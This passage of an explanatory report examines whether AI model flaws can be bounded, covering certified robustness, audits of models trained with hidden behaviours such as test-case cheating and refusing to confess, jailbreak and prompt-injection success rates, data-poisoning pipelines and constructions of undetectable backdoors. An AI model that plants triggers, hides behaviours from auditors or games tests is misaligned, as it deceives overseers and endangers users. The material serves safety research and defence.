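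The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a large network, so testers estimate them from samples. To state with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99, a tester needs at least 688 noisy copies, and all 688 must get the same label. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester can reduce by taking more samples.

### Why these guarantees do not cover a reworded email

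A photograph can change by a thousandth of a brightness step, but an email can change only by whole characters or words. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Researchers can prove things about how the model responds to small changes in those numbers, but most of the changed lists don't correspond to any token.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. For 45 of 50 samples, they certified that small changes to the embeddings would not alter which of the 20 most likely next tokens ranked first. Across the whole vocabulary, they could certify only 20 of the 50 samples. These certificates are weaker than full proofs because they rely partly on a sampled estimate, which the researchers doubled for safety.

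The allowed changes to the embeddings were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so changing a single word of an email takes an attacker outside the certified region. The certificate also covers only whether the next token stays the same. If a model were about to obey a hostile instruction, such a certificate would show that it would still obey after a tiny change to the embeddings.

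The sentence classifiers in the competition come closer to the problem of rewording. Their designers generated reworded versions of a sentence, used a separate language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The winning verifier proved that every point got the right label in 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. But a point in the box may not match any real sentence, and a rewording the designers did not think of may fall outside it. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the 30 numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

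Smoothing has the same limitation. Researchers could replace the numerical noise with random word changes, but they would need a different theorem, which would cover only the changes it described. An attacker is not limited to those changes and can rewrite the whole email, translate it or make it ten times longer.

### Auditing a model for a hidden behaviour

Interpretability researchers can study a model without a numerical rule. They record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and look for patterns they can understand. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations into separate features, and researchers label each feature by the texts in which it appears. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations and watch how the model's answers change.

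In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help to find a flaw that is known to exist. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One copy subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. The researchers implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

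An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Tools that used activations helped only with some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they slightly lowered its average success rate. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and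 had the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The sparse autoencoder did help in some cases. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight of 16 when it could see the model's features. Several of those features concerned regulation, which suggested what to ask. But the text-completion tool found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. With the model that cheated on programming tasks, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but this relevant evidence wasn't enough to suggest the right hypothesis. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

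These rates could understate how well the best audits work today, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger investigator might use the same evidence better. They could also overstate it, since behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, as Sheshadri and colleagues note. The scoring also did not penalise wrong guesses, and the investigator would have made ten guesses even about a model with no hidden behaviour.

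Even taken at face value, the results show that a firm learns little from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour, and that its audit would find one 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%, or to 8% with the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models. Repeating the audit helps less than these figures suggest, because the investigator found some behaviours in almost every run and others in almost none.

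A finding about a model's internals may also hold only for the inputs on which researchers observed it. Earlier work had identified two components of GPT-2 that both seemed to spot repeated words. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 sentences. For one component, they could prove in all 60 cases that its main focus would stay the same after a tiny change to the embeddings. For the other, they could prove this in only one case. That component might still keep its focus in the other 59, but the failed proofs show that observing a few examples isn't enough to establish a general rule.

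### Large programs are opaque too

Arguably, nobody fully understands a large program either. No one at the firm has read all of vLLM and its libraries, and the Log4Shell flaw was in public code for more than eight years. In theory, programs are even harder to verify than networks. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for checking what programs do, while a verifier for ReLU networks can always reach an answer given enough time.

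Nobody has bounded the unknown flaws in a large program either, but the evidence suggests that code is less opaque than a model, because a problem in code is easier to understand once someone has found it. Log4j's developers added a fix to the code 11 days after the first report because they could trace the attack to one feature. Outside reviewers could check the flaws reported from Anthropic's scans of open-source projects because each report concerned particular code. A successful run in AuditBench ends with a sentence describing the model's behaviour, but doesn't identify which weights cause it.

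Programmers also divide their work into parts. An engineer can verify an image decoder by itself, and the result still holds in any larger program that uses the decoder as intended. Training doesn't divide a model into parts with separate jobs and defined interfaces, so a proof about one layer establishes little about the model's final output.

Methods for checking code are also more mature than those for checking neural networks. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition for software verifiers. That competition also tests validators, which are separate programs that check the verifiers' results. In the neural network competition, checkable proofs are still a long-term goal.

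A direct test would plant the same number of flaws in a program and in a model, and give one team the same time and computing budget for each. It would count the flaws the team finds, traces to a cause, and removes without damaging anything else. If the results for the program and the model were similar on all three counts, the reply would be right. Present evidence suggests the gap between them would be largest in tracing flaws to a cause.

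### What would show that inspection can bound a model's flaws

One convincing result would be a proof that a full-sized language model follows a rule for all text up to a certain length. For the email assistant, the rule might be that no email of up to 1,000 tokens can make the model request a message to an outside address unless the employee has asked for one. The proof would have to cover all 10^5,000 possible emails and be checkable by a separate program.

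Interpretability researchers could use a blind trial to set a statistical limit on how often they miss flaws. One team, knowing the inspectors' methods, would plant flaws designed to evade them in some models and leave others clean. The inspectors would have to identify the flawed models and the cause of each flaw. To claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one flaw in 100, they would have to find all of about 300 planted flaws without flagging any clean models as flawed. Even then, the limit would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and some backdoors provably escape inspection under certain cryptographic assumptions.

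To go further, inspectors would need to explain the model's computation fully enough to identify every internal route by which an email could trigger the mail tool. Other researchers could then block those routes and invite attackers to find another. If years of determined attempts failed, and the explanation also correctly predicted how the model responded to new emails, the firm would have good reason to believe the list was complete.

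## Whether testing can bound what a model will do

Nobody can yet explain a model's computation completely enough to predict how often it will fail, so a firm has to run its assistant and count the failures. Even if the firm finds none, there may be failures it did not trigger, but statistics can put an upper limit on how common they are.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests, and a tester tries *n* requests at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is above about 3/*n*, that chance is below 5%, because ln(0.05) is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

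After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million such tests, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Testers usually have another model grade the answers, because there are too many for people to read. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared one such grader with human judgements and found that it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. With that grader, 10,000 tests with no recorded failures provide only as much evidence as about 7,640 perfectly graded ones, and the limit rises to about 3,900 failures a day.

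A test can also miss harmful behavior because the tester asked each question only once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then drew 10,000 answers to each request, with the model choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do. For 74.0% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. Olmo 3 7B did best of the five, but its figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

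### Forecasting the worst request

A refusal is more informative if the tester knows how close the model came to complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They call the chance that a single answer to a request shows the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

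1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each request in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. For each of the ten, work out the share of test requests that score at least as high. This is 1/1,000 for the top request, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, through the ten points.
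5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of requests in the deployment. Converting the score at that point back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of the *n* requests.

For example, suppose that 1% of 1,000 test requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and that the highest probability among the 1,000 is 10⁻⁴. Narrowing the group tenfold, from the top 10 requests to the top one, cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of those 100,000 requests is therefore forecast to get a harmful answer about one time in 60, although no tested request had a probability above one in 10,000.

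The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight at the high end. They justify this by analogy with how language models improve during training. The analogy isn't a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

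### How accurate the forecasts were

In one study, a model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a request draws out the dangerous information) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

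The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so those misses mostly involved tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is.

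Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because a computer can calculate it without generating any answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a specific keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were also right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

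Small risks add up over many requests, as they do over an attacker's repeated attempts, so the worst request is not the only concern. The researchers found that the combined risk could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed.

### Measuring the risk of a single request

Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in sentence with a direct estimate of how often a request gets any harmful answer. Drawing answers until enough harmful ones appear would be slow if they are rare. The researchers instead steered a copy of the model towards harmful answers by adding a pattern to its activations, drew answers from the copy, and corrected for the steering. For *k* sampled answers *x*, the estimate is

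(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) × P(*x*)/Q(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, P(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and Q(*x*) is the steered copy's. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to give them. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then one half times 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. In 500 answers from the original model, they would probably have seen no harmful ones at all.

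The method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, which made it practical to test different wordings of the same request. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, about spreading hatred of foreigners, Llama 3.1 8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million. For one rewording of that request, the chance was 28%, roughly two million times higher. A tester who had measured the risk precisely for the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the risk for the reworded version.

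Measuring risk across many wordings of a request works better. The researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so almost every question had rewordings in both groups. This made the test easier than predicting the risk of questions nobody has thought of.

The method needs access to the weights, and the researchers tried it only on small models that answer a single question without reasoning first. The firm with the email assistant has its model's weights, so it could use the method. It would need to adapt the method to an assistant that uses tools, and to choose emails that represent the ones the assistant will receive.

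### Attackers do not choose requests at random

Both forecasting methods assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say they simulated attackers who do not adapt, though real attackers may. Their forecast for 90,000 requests concerns the worst of 90,000 random draws. An adaptive attacker reads the model's refusals, rewrites the request and tries again, and can reach a request that a billion random draws would not produce.

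Failure rates can change a lot even without adaptation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For prompts about violent crime, it rose from 1.56% to about 16.7%, so a developer who had tested only the unchanged prompts would have underestimated the rate under attack by a factor of about ten.

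Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a model may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. If so, a good score on known jailbreaks may not carry over to a jailbreak written in a new style.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The 1% was a fair measurement for the fixed set, which included no attacks by anyone who had studied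 the defence.

These results show that a low failure rate on fixed attacks does not limit what an adaptive attacker can achieve. They do not mean that a commercial model will fail 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also tested each defence by itself, while some developers combine several.

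### How this differs from fuzzing

Fuzzing has the same weakness, because the Good-Turing estimate does not cover an attacker who reads the code. Adaptive attackers are also familiar in security. Nasr and colleagues point out that specialists in computer security and cryptography call a defence robust only if the strongest attackers cannot reliably get past it. Many defences for language models had never been tested against such attackers, so some of the gap between their reported and actual strength came from poor testing, which researchers can improve.

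Even with better testing, AI models would still differ from conventional software in some ways. Someone fuzzing an image decoder can record which lines of code have run and direct the next tests at the rest. A model has no equivalent list of untested parts, because harmless and hostile emails pass through much the same computation. A single check in the decoder can also cover every oversized image, whereas rewording a model's input without changing its meaning can raise the risk two million times.

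Failures are also harder to recognise and reproduce in AI models than in conventional software. A fuzzer can detect a crash automatically and usually reproduce it by running the same file again, but a model may give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader may miss it.

A memory-safe language or a proof can still protect the decoder when an attacker uses inputs that nobody tested. This is the most important difference from a large language model, which has no comparable guarantee against a hostile email. Testing therefore has to provide nearly all the evidence about how the model will respond.

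### The cost of a jailbreak as a limit

Another approach is to estimate how much effort an attack would take. Cryptographers already rely on this kind of limit. An attacker could in principle guess the key to a good cipher, but doing so would take more computing power than anyone has.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, estimated the price of jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 that an experienced tester put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field and continued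 only with those that worked on at least four.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the models is large and probably real, since all four faced the same attacks. Timm and colleagues think the two stronger models benefited from more than a year of work on layered safeguards. FAR.AI says in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

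The $14,000 figure is a minimum that reflects how much testing FAR.AI did, not how strong a particular model is. It comes from the 3/*n* rule. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in 1,000 of all such combinations do. An attacker drawing from the same collection would have to try at least 333 on average, which the researchers estimated would cost $14,000. Grok and Gemini have the same minimum for biological weapons, where random search found nothing against them either. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many tests and still found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times higher.

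It is also an average. If exactly three in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker who spent a tenth of the money would still have about a 9% chance of finding one.

The lower prices also depend on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's announcement puts the cost of a universal Grok jailbreak for cyberattacks at $24, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives a figure of $206, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The models ranked in the same order under every variation the researchers tried.

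### What the price leaves out

The estimate applies to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's own tools. Against Gemini, 46% of an expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. The expert found none against the two stronger models, but Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

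AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with it. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, and its clean result is consistent with a successful repair. But the June case shows that a strong model can have a weakness serious enough for a government to restrict the model.

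FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate also doesn't apply directly to the email assistant, because FAR.AI tested chat models that could not use tools, and its attackers were the users, not strangers sending email. A firm with a similar estimate for prompt injection would still have to compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. An attacker who spent $14,000 to steal files worth $5,000 from one firm would lose money, but if the same hostile text worked on 1,000 firms with the same assistant, the attack would cost $14 per firm. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating a defence as secure if an attacker can overcome it by running ordinary hardware for a day, and $14,000 is closer to the cost of doing that than to the cost of breaking a cipher.

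Newer tests also found differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using attacks from public competitions. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. These figures count single breaks, not universal jailbreaks, so they are not comparable with FAR.AI's. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would pass any test that measured only jailbreaks.

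### New flaws per unit of effort

To tell whether a model is running out of flaws, researchers would need a long record of how many new flaws people find for a given amount of work, rather than a price at one moment. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. That is a big improvement, though every system the institute tested still broke eventually. The increase is also hard to interpret, because developers were changing the models while attackers were changing their methods.

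FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. Because a new version can change the results this much, a useful record would have to follow a single version of a model, with its safeguards unchanged. Companies replace their own models too often for this, but an open-weight model, like the one the email assistant uses, stays available.

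Suppose a team searches a model in blocks of 100 hours and counts only new flaws, since ten variations on one trick are closer to one flaw than to ten. If it finds 20 flaws in the first block, 10 in the second and five in the third, the total is heading for about 40, and each further flaw takes longer to find than the last. If it finds 20 in every block, there is no sign of a limit.

A falling count of new flaws could reflect the searchers' limits, as it can when people repeatedly search a program, so researchers would need to bring in new teams with different methods at intervals. They could run the same experiment on a fixed version of an image decoder to compare the model with conventional software. If both counts fell and stayed low when new teams arrived, testing would bound a model's flaws about as well as it bounds a program's. A count that stayed low only for the decoder would be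 direct evidence for the view that nobody can list a model's flaws.

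## Whether corrupted training data can be detected, and how it combines with software flaws

Testers have some chance of finding a model's accidental flaws, but a planted flaw is harder to find because the attacker can choose to have it triggered by an input that no tester would try. Data poisoning lets an attacker plant such a flaw without breaking into the developer's computers, since much of a language model's training data comes from web pages that strangers can write or edit.

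### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which the same unusual text always follows a rare string of characters, the trigger. At first the model might give the unusual text's next token a probability of one in a million, for an error of 13.8, which training then reduces. After enough poisoned documents, the model gives the unusual text a high probability whenever the trigger appears. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo this. The model behaves normally on other text.

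The attacker now has something like a private zero-day. Nobody can find it by reading code, because it exists only in the weights, and ordinary tests don't reveal it either. If the trigger is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random ten-token string has a one in 10^50 chance of matching it, so even billions of random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Other people are also much less likely to rediscover a backdoor than an accidental flaw, because only its maker knows the trigger. But each use risks exposing the trigger, because it can leave a copy in the firm's logs.

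### 250 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

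The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for getting the most from a computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

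Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without first teaching the model to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average error per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

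With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't prevent the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution.

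They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. If a firm fine-tunes an assistant on its own emails, adding more clean emails may not protect it from poisoned ones.

The figure of 250 documents has several limits. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse requests. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger they had planted to make a model switch from English to German. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also finds that sensitivity to poison depends on a model's size and on how far its training has progressed.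 Producing gibberish is also much simpler than finding a confidential file and sending it out, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document study does not prove that so few documents could plant a complex form of data theft in a leading model.

### An agent that runs an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model further, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

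The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produced the attacker's command.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string in text attached to the request | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The company name is the more worrying trigger because the attacker doesn't have to send anything. An employee of that company sets off the backdoor by mentioning an ordinary file path. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

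Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did about as well as clean models on capability tests, so an ordinary evaluation would not have raised suspicion.

The attack's success also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. With the company-name trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time when the documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, but only 3.2% of the time when they imitated conversations with an agent. Hu and colleagues think that later training may overwrite an imitated response but leave a false belief uncorrected. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out.

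At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this attack used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. That result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test the more effective company-name trigger with so few documents. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the intended behaviour, and nobody has measured it for an assistant that searches files and sends email.

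### Getting poisoned text into a training run

An attacker's documents have no effect unless a developer trains a model on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely this is for comments on public web pages. They used saved pages from Common Crawl, a large web archive that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones instead of posting any online.

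Comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes feasible. Moderation or login requirements would raise the number of pages needed, because the calculation includes every page with comments as if the attacker could post there.

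Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions. Rewriting might therefore stop the 250-document attack, while poison written as ordinary prose could survive it.

Graf and colleagues also found that later training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. Their poison made models favour one company over a rival. After being trained to follow instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they planted a fixed command with a trigger rather than a general preference. It is unclear which result would hold for the much larger models that firms use.

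Image collections that are only lists of web addresses can be easier to poison, because an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put a different picture there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60.

A developer can search the training data for poison, but the near-constant number of documents an attack needs makes this difficult. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to submit 25,000, so the filter makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Searching for suspicious strings may also fail, since earlier researchers taught models to respond to prompts that never appeared in the training data. The firm with the email assistant usually can't search the data because it has only the finished model.

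### A trigger that only its maker can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a more powerful attacker, who trains the model and delivers it to a customer. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company for a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to charge applicants for a small change to their details that guarantees approval.

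Their method uses a digital signature, which shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The holder uses the secret key to calculate a signature for each message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. The company plants the backdoor in three steps:

1. It creates a secret key and a public key.
2. It adds a calculation to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and checks them with the public key.
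3. If the signature is valid, this calculation replaces the model's answer with the one the company wants. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

An applicant who has paid might hide the signature in the last digits of several figures on the form. Anyone else who found an input on which the altered model and the original give different answers would have forged a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, finding such an input is too. Reading every weight doesn't help a tester, because the weights contain only the public key.

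Someone who sees a customer's altered application can't adapt it for another applicant, since each signature fits only one message. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that secure signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse.

The result is black-box undetectability, meaning an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot tell that the model has a backdoor. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the signature check is easy to discover in the weights, so an auditor who has them could reject the model without being able to trigger the backdoor.

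### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the auditor now has every weight and the training data, and still has no efficient way to tell the altered model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two types of small network with one hidden layer. One of them calculates

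sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))),

where *x* is the input, the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The expression *g*ᵢ·*x* means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

A malicious trainer chooses a secret list *s* and draws the *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ·*s* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's decision. The trainer uses the normal training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

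To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to solve lattice problems, which involve finding unusually short steps between points of a grid with many dimensions. For the other type of network, the auditor would have to solve a different problem, sparse PCA, which involves detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many random numbers.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the cosine version. Someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to an input that work at least as well as the trainer's, so the backdoor gives the trainer no special power even though it is hidden.

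*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to much larger classes of model. The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two of them behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The trainer converts the model into a circuit of simple logical operations, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network.

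For a language model, the delivered network contains both an honest model and a malicious one, and the trigger switches between them. Text has no low-order digits to hide a key in, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker can hide a binary message in ordinary-looking text, for example as a pattern of typing errors. An email with the right misspellings could switch the assistant to the malicious model.

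The researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The proof requires honest developers to scramble their models in the same way, and the scrambling is far too inefficient for practical use. The proof also leaves open whether someone who sees one trigger for a language model could reuse it.

Two later results cover more realistic networks, though neither covers language models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint signal to a finished image classifier's weights and cover it with random noise. They prove that, if sparse PCA is as hard as experts believe, no efficient auditor can tell the result from a model with only the noise. An auditor with the original file would see that someone had changed the weights, and could reject the model for that reason alone. Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first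 layer consists of fixed random numbers. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost identical outputs, which could cause a false match. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor would have only a small chance of detecting it.

| Construction | Models covered | Could an auditor with the weights detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Yes |
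| Altered random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues | Two types with one hidden layer | No, if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
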